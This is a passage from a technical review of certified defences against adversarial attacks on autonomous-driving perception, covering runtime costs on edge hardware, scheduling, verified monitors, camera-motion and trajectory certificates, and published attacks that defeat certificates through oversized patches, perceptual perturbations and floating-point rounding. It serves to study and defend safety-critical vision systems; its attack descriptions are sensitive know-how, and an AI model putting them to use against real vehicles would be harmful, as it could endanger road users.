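Running one image at a time can leave much of a graphics processor idle. In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) measured 92 milliseconds per image for a vision transformer on the Orin Nano and 95 milliseconds on the Jetson Orin, which has up to twice as many graphics cores. The larger chip was no faster, probably because a single image did not keep it busy.

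Batching processes several images in one run. It uses cores that would otherwise be idle, and the chip can load each layer's weights once for the whole batch. *Batch-MOT* (Kang, Lee and colleagues) uses batching to shorten the execution time of object tracking while still guaranteeing deadlines. Batching suits replica voting because all the replicas of a frame are available at once. When successive frames are batched, the first must wait for the others. At 30 frames per second, the first frame in a batch of four waits 100 milliseconds.

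Once the chip is fully occupied, more replicas take proportionally more time. Suppose a batch takes 5 milliseconds plus 0.5 milliseconds per replica. Six replicas fit between two frames if the chip runs them one at a time, and 56 fit if it runs them in a single batch. Doubling the batch size to 112 would nearly double the time. Batching also reduces the benefit of stopping early. A test that could stop after 43 unanimous replicas saves nothing if the chip processes them in a batch of 64.

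The averages in the table above may be optimistic for the same reason. If the runs of 100,000 replicas used large batches, a batch of 27 would take longer per replica.

The measured pass times allow a rough comparison of the defences discussed so far, using a vision transformer on 224 by 224 images:

| Defence | Passes per frame | A100, 1.24 ms per pass | Orin Nano, 92 ms per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
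| PREDICT, smallest sample | 11 | 14 ms | 1.0 s |
| PatchCleanser, all labels agree | 36 | 44 ms | 3.3 s |
| ProxC | 51 | 63 ms | 4.7 s |
| PatchCleanser, worst case with stored results | 666 | 0.8 s | 61 s |
| CertMask | 1,176 | 1.5 s | 108 s |
| CERTIFY | 100,000 | 124 s | 2.5 hours |

Only the smallest PREDICT vote meets the 33-millisecond limit, and only on the A100. Batching would shorten the times on the Orin Nano, but even a tenfold speedup would leave every defence in the table too slow. Lyu and colleagues call PatchCleanser impractical for real-time use, but by these figures CertMask, the defence they propose, is slower than PatchCleanser.

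Memory limits the size of a batch. A colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels holds 6.2 million values, or 25 megabytes at four bytes each. A hundred replicas take up 2.5 gigabytes, about a third of the memory on the Orin Nano. The first layer of a ResNet-50 would turn them into 13 gigabytes of intermediate results, which do not fit. Storing each value in two bytes would halve these amounts. The board could also run several smaller batches in turn, though this would be somewhat slower.

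Batching shortens the run but does not reduce the arithmetic, so it saves less energy than time. If the Orin Nano draws 10 watts, certifying one image in 91.8 seconds uses 918 joules. A vote that fills the 33 milliseconds between frames uses only a third of a joule, but repeating it for every frame keeps the board at full power, which shortens a drone's flight time. Defences that do not use replicas also need energy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that, on a laptop, their patch defence uses 15.8 joules per batch of two to four images, and two alternatives use 20.6 and 48.9 joules.

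### Why average speed is not enough

Engineers plan a safety-critical system around each task's worst-case execution time, which is the longest the task can take on the given hardware, whatever the input and whatever else the computer is doing. For neural networks, they often use the longest time they have observed instead, but a later run may take longer.

Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, repeatedly timed eleven programs used in self-driving software, giving each the same input. These are five of their results:

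| Program | Task | Mean time | Slowest minus fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | object detection | 173 ms | 57 ms |
| Faster R-CNN | object detection | 413 ms | 128 ms |
| LaneNet | lane detection | 82 ms | 282 ms |
| PINet | lane detection | 127 ms | 263 ms |
| Deeplabv3 | segmentation | 149 ms | 19 ms |

LaneNet finished within 160 milliseconds in over 95% of runs, but its slowest run took 340 milliseconds. A scheduler that reserves 340 milliseconds for every run leaves at least 180 of them unused in most runs. Liu and colleagues cite a limit of 100 milliseconds for a car travelling at 40 km/h, so that the car gets a new result about every metre. Six of their seven neural networks had average times above this limit.

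Part of the variation comes from the scene. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, the times for Faster R-CNN and PINet differed widely between city, residential and road images, while YOLOv3's did not. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, so it does more computation when a scene contains more possible objects. Liu and colleagues took these measurements with the chip's clock speed fixed and other user programs closed, so the variation is likely to be larger in a car, where programs compete for memory and processors. A worst-case estimate must also allow for inputs designed to slow a detector. On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence in *Underload* (2024) raised the frame rate under such attacks from 13 to 43 frames per second.

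Designing for the slowest run reduces the number of replicas a car can count on. YOLOv3's slowest run took at most a third longer than its mean. If a batch of replicas varied as much, the A100's 27 replicas would fall to 20. LaneNet's slowest run took four times its mean, and that much variation would leave only six replicas, too few for PREDICT.

Dropping replicas that miss the deadline can bias the vote. For example, if a two-stage detector takes longer on replicas in which it finds a pedestrian, the replicas that finish in time would produce too many votes for "no pedestrian". To keep the proof valid, the defence can count unfinished replicas as votes against the leading label. It must do the same for replicas that a confidence filter discards.

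A set of tasks is schedulable under a given scheduling rule if every task meets its deadline even when all of them take their worst-case time. Suppose three tasks share one processor:

- a detector that needs 15 milliseconds out of every 33.3 (45% of the time)
- a lane network that needs 10 milliseconds out of every 33.3 (30%)
- a planner that needs 20 milliseconds out of every 100 (20%)

If each task only has to finish before its next run, and the processor can always switch to the task with the nearest deadline, all tasks can meet their deadlines as long as total processor use does not exceed 100%. Here it is 95%, and the remaining 5% gives the defence 1.7 milliseconds per frame, enough to process one replica at the A100's speed.

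A graphics processor often has to finish a batch before it can start another task. A 25-millisecond batch could make an emergency-braking check miss a 20-millisecond deadline, even on a lightly loaded chip. Smaller batches reduce this delay but use the chip less efficiently.

Splitting a task into required and optional parts can help a system meet its deadlines. *CF-DETR* (2025) divides object detection into a coarse pass, which is guaranteed to find critical objects before the deadline, and an optional fine pass that improves overall accuracy. A voting defence could similarly require 15 replicas, which are usually enough to classify a clear frame, and add more when time allows. The designer would have to divide the permitted error rate α between the two stages or use a confidence sequence.

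### Speed and resistance of uncertified patch defences

Defences without a proof are often presented as the fast alternative. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, timed nine of them on images of 416 by 416 pixels and tested them against attackers who knew the defence:

| Defence | Time per image | Frames per second | Resistance to adaptive attacks |
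|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 44 ms | 23 | low |
| Adyolo | 62 ms | 16 | low |
| NutNet | 71 ms | 14 | lower than DIFFender |
| Zmask | 417 ms | 2.4 | relatively high |
| NAPGuard | 459 ms | 2.2 | low |
| LGS | 832 ms | 1.2 | low |
| Jedi | 3.4 s | 0.3 | relatively high |
| DIFFender | 12.2 s | 0.08 | relatively high |
| PAD | about 30 s | 0.03 | relatively high |

None of these defences reached 30 frames per second, and the three fastest were among the more vulnerable. Zmask was the fastest of the more resistant defences but gave limited protection even against ordinary patches. Across eleven detectors, it raised average precision for people from 31% to 57%, compared with 77% for NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complex model, which makes patches hard for an attacker to optimise. That difficulty is weak evidence of security, because Athalye and colleagues broke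 defences that relied on similar difficulties.

PatchBlock, a defence by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, suppresses image regions with unusual statistics before the image reaches the network. It runs on the CPU while the network runs on the GPU. On the Orin Nano, it took 0.32 seconds for a 224 by 224 image and about 1.4 seconds for a 416 by 416 detection image. The slower of two parallel stages sets the frame rate, so PatchBlock limits the system to about three images per second for classification and fewer than one for detection. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless describe these times as feasible for real-time use.

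### Running the certified detector only under attack

In *ARES*, Park, Baek and Lee (2025) propose running a detector with a certified defence against patches only when the system detects an attack. The rest of the time, the car runs a faster detector with little protection.

The idea comes from mixed-criticality scheduling, in which a computer normally runs all its tasks but gives priority to the critical ones in an emergency. Switching modes is difficult because unfinished work from the fast mode competes with the first long runs of the robust detector. *ARES* therefore includes a component that manages tasks during the switch, a formal schedulability analysis and a method for assigning the best priorities.

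In the experiments, the frame rate rose by up to 8.9 times over the baseline. Park and colleagues also generated random sets of tasks and measured the share that the analysis accepted as schedulable. This acceptance ratio improved by 40.8% to 62.9%.

The gain in frame rate depends on how rarely the robust detector runs. Suppose the fast detector takes 15 milliseconds and the robust one 134. If the robust detector handles one frame in ten, the average time per frame is 27 milliseconds, and the system is five times as fast as one that always uses the robust detector. During an attack there is no gain, and the car gets a result only every 134 milliseconds, during which it travels 2.7 metres at 45 mph.

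A more serious objection is that the certificate, which holds against every patch within its bound, now applies only to frames that the attack detector flags. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the fast detector and also evades the attack detector, the system stays in its fast mode and the certified detector never runs. Unless the attack detector is also certified, an adaptive attacker can focus on evading it. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest this threat is realistic, because the patch detectors fast enough to check most frames were also easy to evade.

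Wu and colleagues use a different trigger in one version of AdROD. It tracks detected objects and switches on its ten detectors when one suddenly disappears. This needs little computation and should catch a patch that starts working as the car approaches. But it would miss a patch that hides a pedestrian from the start, because that pedestrian is never tracked.

False alarms matter less for safety if the schedulability analysis also covers the slow mode. An attacker who triggers the switch to that mode can then lower the frame rate but cannot make tasks miss their deadlines.

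A certified alarm would remove the dependence on an unproven detector. Minority Reports, for example, provides one for image classification, but it needs 36 passes on every frame, which loses most of the speed that switching was meant to gain.

The certified detector can also run at regular intervals, whether or not anything looks suspicious. Xiang and colleagues suggest this for ObjectSeeker, which needs 120 masked passes in addition to the normal one. The 15-millisecond detector on the Jetson AGX Xavier leaves time for one masked pass after each frame's normal detection. A complete certified result would then take 120 frames, or four seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 80 metres. This limits how long an attack can go unnoticed, but four seconds is too long to react to a pedestrian stepping into the road.

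### A verified monitor beside the network

Engineers can also leave the network uncertified and pair it with a simpler program whose behaviour they can verify. The Simplex architecture takes this approach, using a verified backup that takes over when a complex controller approaches an unsafe state. Perception Simplex applies it to obstacle detection. It groups lidar points into obstacles with a classical algorithm instead of a neural network, and intervenes if the main system has missed an obstacle that matters for safety.

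Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain when this detection is guaranteed. An obstacle at distance x must have a height of at least

kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, for example, the monitor is certain to detect an obstacle 0.8 metres tall at 60 metres.

The guaranteed distance determines the maximum safe speed. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, starting half a second after the obstacle comes within range, can stop within 60 metres from speeds of up to 24 metres per second (54 mph). With the four-second delay of the ObjectSeeker schedule, the limit would be 12 metres per second (27 mph).

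Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, which causes unnecessary stops even when the network is working correctly. Bansal and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the two parts exchange information:

1. The main system proposes an action, and the monitor checks it against its safety constraints.
2. If the action fails, the monitor sends the constraints back and requests a new plan.
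3. If the new plan also fails, the monitor carries out its own safe action.

Every action the car takes has therefore either passed the check or come from the monitor. The proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that a safe fallback is always available, and that the sensor operates within its stated limits. It holds even if the network is wrong and nobody notices an attack.

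This is a clear advantage over switching detectors for the sticker attacks in this report, because a printed pattern does not change an obstacle's shape in the lidar data. However, lasers that add or remove lidar points could violate the assumption about the sensor. The monitor also establishes only that an obstacle exists, so it cannot recognise a stop sign and does not protect against the sign attacks described earlier.

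Bansal and colleagues also let the monitor use the network's lane detection to judge more accurately which obstacles are in the car's path. They derive conditions under which the original guarantee still holds. They model faults as random events that spread between components with fixed probabilities, but an attacker can cause a fault deliberately and choose when it happens. A dirty-looking road patch like the one designed by Sato and colleagues might therefore cause errors in both the steering and the monitor's estimate of the car's path.

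## Tests on driving, motion and control tasks

A certificate can cover a physical change, such as a tilted camera, if the defence adds its noise to the angle or distance instead of the pixels. In simulated rooms, this method guaranteed the right label for 82% of test views while the camera moved up to 10 centimetres forwards or backwards. Guarantees for whole sequences of frames are much weaker, because an attacker can react to what the vehicle has already done.

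### Noise on an angle or a distance

Moving a camera sideways by a few centimetres can change most of the pixel values in its image. The ℓ2 size of that change is usually far larger than the radii in the benchmarks. But the change comes from a single parameter, the camera's sideways position, so a defence can make each replica a view from a slightly different, randomly chosen position.

The proof for Gaussian noise still holds if displacements add up, so that moving 3 centimetres and then another 5 gives the same view as moving 8. The radius formula is unchanged, but σ and R are now in metres or degrees. With σ = 10 centimetres and a vote share of 0.95, moving up to 16 centimetres along that axis cannot change the label.

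Six numbers describe a camera's position and orientation. Changing all six by ε produces an ℓ2 change of only 2.4ε, compared with 388ε for changing every pixel value of a 224 by 224 colour image by ε. But the guarantee covers only images the camera could take from nearby positions, so it does not cover stickers or lasers.

Rotating a flat picture is slightly harder to certify because each rotation interpolates between pixels, so two rotations in a row don't give exactly the same image as one rotation by the total angle. In *Certification of Semantic Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer and colleagues (2020) developed an early method that handles several types of interpolation. It certified some ImageNet images against rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

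### Camera motion

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, applied this voting method to robot vision. They tested it on 120 views from 2.8 metres away in MetaRoom, a simulated room they built with 20 household objects. Each certificate used 1,000 altered copies and an error rate of 1%. They set σ equal to the range they wanted to certify, so a view passed if its vote share was provably above 0.84.

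The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 trained on displaced views. In the two "worst of 100" columns, a view counts as correct only if the label is right at all 100 camera positions tested.

| Camera movement | Range | Clean accuracy, smoothed | Worst of 100, unsmoothed | Worst of 100, smoothed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | ±10 cm | 86.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
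| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 94.2% | 84.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0% | 86.7% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 85.0% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

Certified accuracy is mostly within five points of the accuracy measured by searching for bad positions, so these certificates understate accuracy much less than those for the median-smoothed detector. A ResNet-50 trained without displaced views still certified 51% to 72% of views, whereas an ordinary ImageNet network under pixel noise certified 4% at radius 0.5. The difference is probably because a displaced view still looks like a normal picture.

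The experiments moved the camera along or around one axis at a time, but a vibrating camera moves in several ways at once. The theorem also covers shifts combined with rotation about a fixed axis. It divides each movement by its noise level and adds the squares. With σ = 10 centimetres and σ = 7 degrees, a 6-centimetre shift with a 5.6-degree roll counts as much as a 10-centimetre shift alone. The replicas would have to vary in both shift and rotation, which could lower the vote share.

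A larger practical problem is that the replicas are views the camera never took, so the defence must either physically move the camera or render them from a dense 3D model of the surroundings. Hu and colleagues had such a model of their simulated room, but a car would need one that included every pedestrian and vehicle nearby.

Another test, with six objects and 114 poses, used a real robot arm with a camera on its hand. Smoothing with ten replicas raised worst-case accuracy by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, or at most four poses. No certificates were calculated for the arm. At the noise level used and an error rate of 1%, a unanimous vote of ten replicas would certify a radius of only about 2 millimetres, while the test moved the camera by up to 12.5 millimetres.

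### Pixel noise on a grid of views

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, add noise to the pixels instead of moving the camera at run time. Before deployment, they render the scene from closely spaced camera positions and certify each view separately. If neighbouring views are similar enough, their certificates also cover every view between them.

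The grid must be so fine that each pixel of an in-between view matches the same pixel in one of its two neighbours. The squared distances from the in-between view to its neighbours then add up to the squared distance between the neighbours, so the nearer neighbour is at most 1/√2 times the distance between the two neighbours away. If two neighbouring views are 0.6 apart, for example, a certified radius just above 0.42 for both is enough.

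With a diffusion denoiser, the method certified 39.2% of views against forward or backward movements of 10 millimetres, compared with 49.1% for camera-motion smoothing. The "approximately 80%" in the paper's abstract is the ratio of these two numbers, not a certified accuracy. Without the denoiser, the method certified 22.3% at 10 millimetres and 14.2% at 100 millimetres. The 2022 method, using a network trained on displaced views, reached a far higher 81.7% at 100 millimetres.

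The grid method needed 3,500 rendered images instead of 10,000. But the theorem requires a vote at every grid position, so if each vote uses 10,000 replicas, one certificate takes 35 million forward passes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no real-world validation, especially for driving, because no suitable outdoor dataset was available.

### Verification without sampling

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that probabilistic certificates are inadequate for safety-critical uses because some can be false. It proposes verifying the network's weights instead, without sampling, but so far this works only for much smaller movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a MetaRoom task with four- and six-layer networks, images of 32 by 56 pixels, and typical movements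 of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. The 10 centimetres of camera-motion smoothing is 10,000 times as far. The sampled version seems more useful for a robot whose camera shakes, because it handles larger movements and its error rate can be reduced with relatively few extra replicas.

Work on exact methods continues. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives limits on each pixel value directly from the camera's position and uses them to test a runway classifier, which it finds vulnerable to camera motion. The paper still describes robustness to camera motion as an open problem. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends verification from a network's labels to a robot's actions.

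### Camera and lidar together

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify detectors that combine a camera with lidar. They used the driving simulator CARLA to place a car in front of the vehicle, then either turned that car by up to 30 degrees each way or varied its distance from 10 to 15 metres. They aim to guarantee that, whichever angle or distance in the range an attacker chooses, the detector still reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and that its 3D box and the true box share more than half of the volume they cover together.

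Like the grid method, *COMMIT* adds noise to the sensor readings and covers the physical change with closely spaced steps, here 0.1 degrees or 1 centimetre. Pixels and lidar points can have different noise levels, σ_x and σ_p. Let M_x and M_p be the largest distances, in pixel values and lidar coordinates, between any reading and the nearest step. The median output then stays above the lowest value, over all steps, of the percentile

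Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).

For example, if the ratios M_x/σ_x and M_p/σ_p are 0.4 and 0.3, the square root is 0.5 and the limit is the 31st percentile. The bounds on M_x and M_p assume that readings between two steps differ no more than those at the steps themselves. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption experimentally but did not prove it.

They used 1,000 replicas per step, or about 600,000 for each rotation scenario, with an overall confidence of 95%. Each cell in the table gives the share of 62 scenarios with a certified detection, followed by the share with a certified accurate box:

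| Detector | Sensors | Turned up to 10° | Up to 20° | Up to 30° | Distance 10–11 m | Distance 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 65% / 42% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 89% / 100% | 50% / 69% | 50% / 53% | 68% / 79% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

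The abstract gives the advantage of combining sensors as at most 48.39%, which matches the last column, where CLOCs certified 48.39% of boxes and the single-sensor detectors certified none. The advantage is larger for rotations of up to 30 degrees, where it is 53.23 percentage points. But for rotations of up to 20 degrees, lidar alone certified every box, while CLOCs certified 69% and FocalsConv none. A second sensor therefore helps only if the detector combines the readings well.

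The scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests. They come from 15 locations in one simulated town, with different car colours and with or without buildings and pedestrians. The camera images are only 64 by 87 pixels.

### Predicting where people will walk

After detecting a pedestrian, a car has to predict where that person will go. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) applies smoothing to networks that use a person's last nine positions to predict the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. The tests use Trajnet++, a benchmark of recorded movements of people in crowds. The defence adds noise to the past positions in each replica, filters some of it out, and takes the median of each predicted coordinate across replicas.

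The input is only 18 numbers, so a replica needs very little memory and computation compared with a replica of an image. A hundred replicas took less than 0.1 seconds on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. The positions in the data are 0.4 seconds apart, so the prediction is ready before the next position arrives.

The certificate covers changes of up to 0.1 metres in ℓ2 size over all 18 numbers. Within that limit, an attacker could move one past position by 10 centimetres or change every coordinate by 2.4 centimetres. So few replicas can be enough because this radius is small relative to the noise, which had a standard deviation (σ) of 0.08 to 0.4 metres. The limits on each coordinate are the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predictions at σ = 0.4, and the 11th and 89th at σ = 0.08.

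These percentiles need a safety margin, because a sample of 100 only estimates them. For an error rate of 0.001, the upper limit should be the 76th of the 100 sorted values at σ = 0.4 and the 99th at σ = 0.08. To cover all 24 predicted coordinates at once at σ = 0.08, the defence would need the full range of sampled values. The published algorithm omits this margin and uses the formula for unlimited replicas, so its certified regions may be somewhat too small.

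| Network | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Certified worst final error | Collision rate, smoothed | Certified collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing makes the predictions only slightly less accurate. The collision rate is the share of examples in which the predicted path runs into another person's recorded path. The certified rate counts every example in which another person is anywhere inside the guaranteed region, so it is higher, at about half. A planner that kept clear of these regions would have much less room to move.

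Bahari and colleagues also tested a version of EqMotion that makes 20 predictions, and the average size of the certified region at the last time step fell from 0.99 to 0.51 metres. But this version certifies the prediction closest to the true path, and a car cannot know in advance which one that is. Adding noise to the paths of everyone in the scene, to cover an attacker who can alter any of them, increased the size from 0.99 to 1.21 metres.

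Combining a certificate for the detector with one for the predictor would be useful, but the detector's bound is too loose. The accuracy requirement in *COMMIT* allows the box around a 4.5-metre car to be 1.5 metres too far forward, while the predictor's certificate holds only for a total error of up to 0.1 metres.

### Why certificates for single frames do not cover a drive

Even if every frame had a correct certificate, an attacker could choose each change to the input after seeing how the car responded to the previous ones. The car's response depends partly on the noise the defence drew, so later changes can depend on earlier noise. The standard proof doesn't cover this case because it compares two noise distributions that differ only by a fixed shift.

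Frames also depend on one another. One wrong steering command changes where the car is, and therefore everything its camera sees next. Guaranteeing that every action stays the same protects the whole drive, but this protection fails if even one frame lacks a certificate. If each frame had an independent 99% chance of being certified, only 37% of 100-frame sequences would be fully certified.

### A guarantee for a whole episode

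Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the result of an entire episode instead of each action. Their method adds noise once to each observation and acts on the network's output, so it needs only one forward pass per step. The attacker has a total budget B for the episode:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to successive observations. The attacker may save the budget for critical moments and adapt to everything that has happened so far. If the episode succeeds with probability p without an attack, it succeeds under attack with probability at least

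Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the same formula as for a single image. Kumar and colleagues proved it by showing that no adaptive attacker can do more damage than the worst case for an attacker who spends the whole budget on a single value in the first observation. For p = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and B = 0.5, the guaranteed success rate is 91%. The guarantee allows individual actions to change, which is reasonable in a game like Pong, where a wrong move matters little while the ball is far away.

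The tests covered two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, and the video games Pong and Freeway. Each certificate used 10,000 complete episodes and had 95% confidence. For Pong and the pole, the guaranteed average score was higher than what undefended players scored under attack. But the Pong result is for a single round of about 100 steps, and the certificates did not scale to a full game.

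Longer episodes are a problem for the same reason as larger images. If the attacker divides a budget B evenly over T frames, each frame receives B/√T. An hour of driving at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, so a budget of 0.5 covers a change of only 0.0015 per frame. Running the trials on real vehicles is also impractical, because ten thousand drives of ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours. Developers would probably have to use a simulator and assume that it matches the road closely enough.

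### A guarantee for an endless stream

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, found a bound that does not weaken as the sequence gets longer. It applies to networks that use only the last w inputs. If the attacker changes the inputs by an average of ε, the average performance falls by at most

w × erf(ε/(2√2σ)).

The error function, erf, here gives the share of one noise distribution that does not overlap with the other. The factor w appears because each input is used in up to w predictions. As in policy smoothing, each prediction needs only one noisy copy of its input.

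The bound is useful only for short windows and small changes. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the bound limits the loss of accuracy to 4 percentage points if the network uses one frame, but to 40 points if it uses ten. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on recognising spoken digits and on recognising activities such as walking from motion sensors, but not on driving. They mostly used short windows, and found that shorter windows gave stronger guarantees.

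A guarantee on average accuracy is weak for a vehicle. A drop of one percentage point allows 36 more seconds of wrong answers in an hour, and the attacker can choose when they occur. Kumar and colleagues mention an attacker who waits until the car approaches a stop sign. The bound assumes that the network's answers do not affect later inputs, but a car's steering determines what its camera records next. Policy smoothing allows for this feedback, but its guarantee weakens as the drive gets longer.

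### Collisions avoided and use in vehicles

None of these studies measures whether certified perception prevents collisions. The certified collision rate of Bahari and colleagues compares predicted paths with recorded ones, and no vehicle reacts to the predictions. Huang and colleagues used a driving simulator, but only to test detection, without a planner or brakes. Policy smoothing connects perception to the final outcome, but only in games and simple control tasks. To show a safety benefit, researchers would have to count crashes in the same drives under attack with and without the defence, including the delay it causes.

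The studies also report no vehicle maker, standard or regulator that relies on such certificates. Honda R&D partly funded the trajectory research, which shows industrial interest but not use in a car. In a review of certified defences for driving perception, Yin and colleagues describe applying them as a task for future systems and recommend reducing the number of samples that randomized smoothing needs. These sources are only weak evidence about current practice, since manufacturers may test such methods without publishing the results.

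## Attack studies and where the guarantees fail

Most published attacks on certified defences succeed without contradicting the mathematics, because a premise of the proof is false in practice: the change to the input exceeds the stated bound, the computer rounds its numbers, or the noise differs from the kind assumed in the proof. Other attacks prevent the system from giving an answer, by slowing it down or lowering its confidence, or weaken the network during training.

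### Large changes that still receive a certificate

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built an attack that does not limit the ℓ2 size of a change and penalises only what a person would notice. It has separate penalties for rough texture, for shifts in the overall colour, and for changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The resulting change smoothly lightens and darkens the image, and can be very large in ℓ2 size while still looking natural. To win the vote, the attack averages the error over 400 noisy copies at each of 300 steps and pushes all the copies towards the same wrong label.

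The attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. A version restricted to pure grey changes succeeded on 98.5%. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a certificate for that label. The table compares the average certified radii of unaltered and attacked images:

| Images | Noise level σ | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
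| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels on that dataset, so a fuller search might find larger radii.

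These results are consistent with the theorem. Every image within the clean frame's radius gets the right label and every image within the attacked frame's radius gets the wrong one, so the two regions cannot overlap, and the attack must be at least as large as the two radii added together. For a CIFAR-10 image with the average radii at σ = 0.5, that is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12, or about five brightness steps if the attacker spreads the change evenly. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image at the same noise level, the minimum is 0.99, or 0.65 of a brightness step. The attacker has to make a larger change because of the certificate, but on a large image the required minimum is still invisible.

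Accepting only inputs with a large reported radius does not reliably filter out attacks. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 would accept about 69% of the unaltered images and 26% of the attacked ones, assuming the radii in each group are normally distributed. On CIFAR-10, such a filter would accept a larger share of the attacked images than of the unaltered ones. An operator therefore cannot judge from the radius how likely the label is to be right.

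This attack requires the network's gradients, the noise level and control over the whole digital image. Ghiasi and colleagues did not try to reproduce the changes with real light and shadow.

### Certificates as a guide for the attacker

The certification procedure can also help an attacker. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the radius that CERTIFY returns for the wrong label. An attacker with a certificate of radius 0.65 for the wrong label can move the image back towards the original by almost 0.65 and keep that label, which makes the change harder to notice. The attacker can also use a certificate for the clean image to skip every change inside its radius.

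*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that exploits certificates. It produced the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller. Keeping the certified radius secret would not help against a white-box attacker, who can compute it.

Attacks often succeed not far outside the certified radius. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, cite an ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues in which an attacker had a 17% chance of finding an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius and a 53% chance within twice the radius.

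### Patches that are too large or too many

Patch certificates depend on the size of the patch in the image, which grows as the car approaches. Suppose a sticker covers 5 of 32 image columns at a distance of 40 metres. With bands of four columns, band smoothing can certify the label if it leads by more than 16 votes. At 20 metres the sticker covers 10 columns, and the lead must exceed 26 votes. At about 15 metres it covers 13 columns, and even a unanimous vote of the 32 bands is not enough. A car at 45 mph goes from 40 to 15 metres away in little more than a second.

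PatchCleanser can fail without warning when the patch is larger than the designer assumed. If no mask covers the whole patch, part of it remains visible in every replica. If that part is enough to make the classifier give every replica the same wrong label, PatchCleanser accepts the label in the first round because the vote is unanimous. Two patches placed far apart can have the same effect. The attacker only has to know or guess the assumed size and number of patches.

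It is safer to assume a larger patch, but doing so lowers certified accuracy, as the earlier PatchCleanser results showed. For road signs, a remedy that loses less accuracy is to crop each sign and rescale it to a fixed size. The sticker then fills the same share of the crop however large the sign appears in the frame. This does not help a detector that processes the whole frame, or stop an attacker from printing a larger sticker.

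### Rounding in computer arithmetic

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples that lie just inside the reported radius because of rounding. Their attacker can inspect the classifier and query the certification procedure. It moves the image straight towards the decision boundary, as far as the reported radius allows, and then tries thousands of neighbouring values that differ only in the last digits.

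The rounding attack by Jin and colleagues succeeded about half the time on simple linear classifiers with random weights, because rounding makes the computed radius too large about as often as too small. In one case the reported radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change had a computed size of 333.6087764918924. When the researchers also allowed for rounding in the size of the change, the success rate fell to about 5%. Rounding errors also affect methods that analyse a network's weights. One such verifier wrongly certified 15.8% of the attacked images for a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

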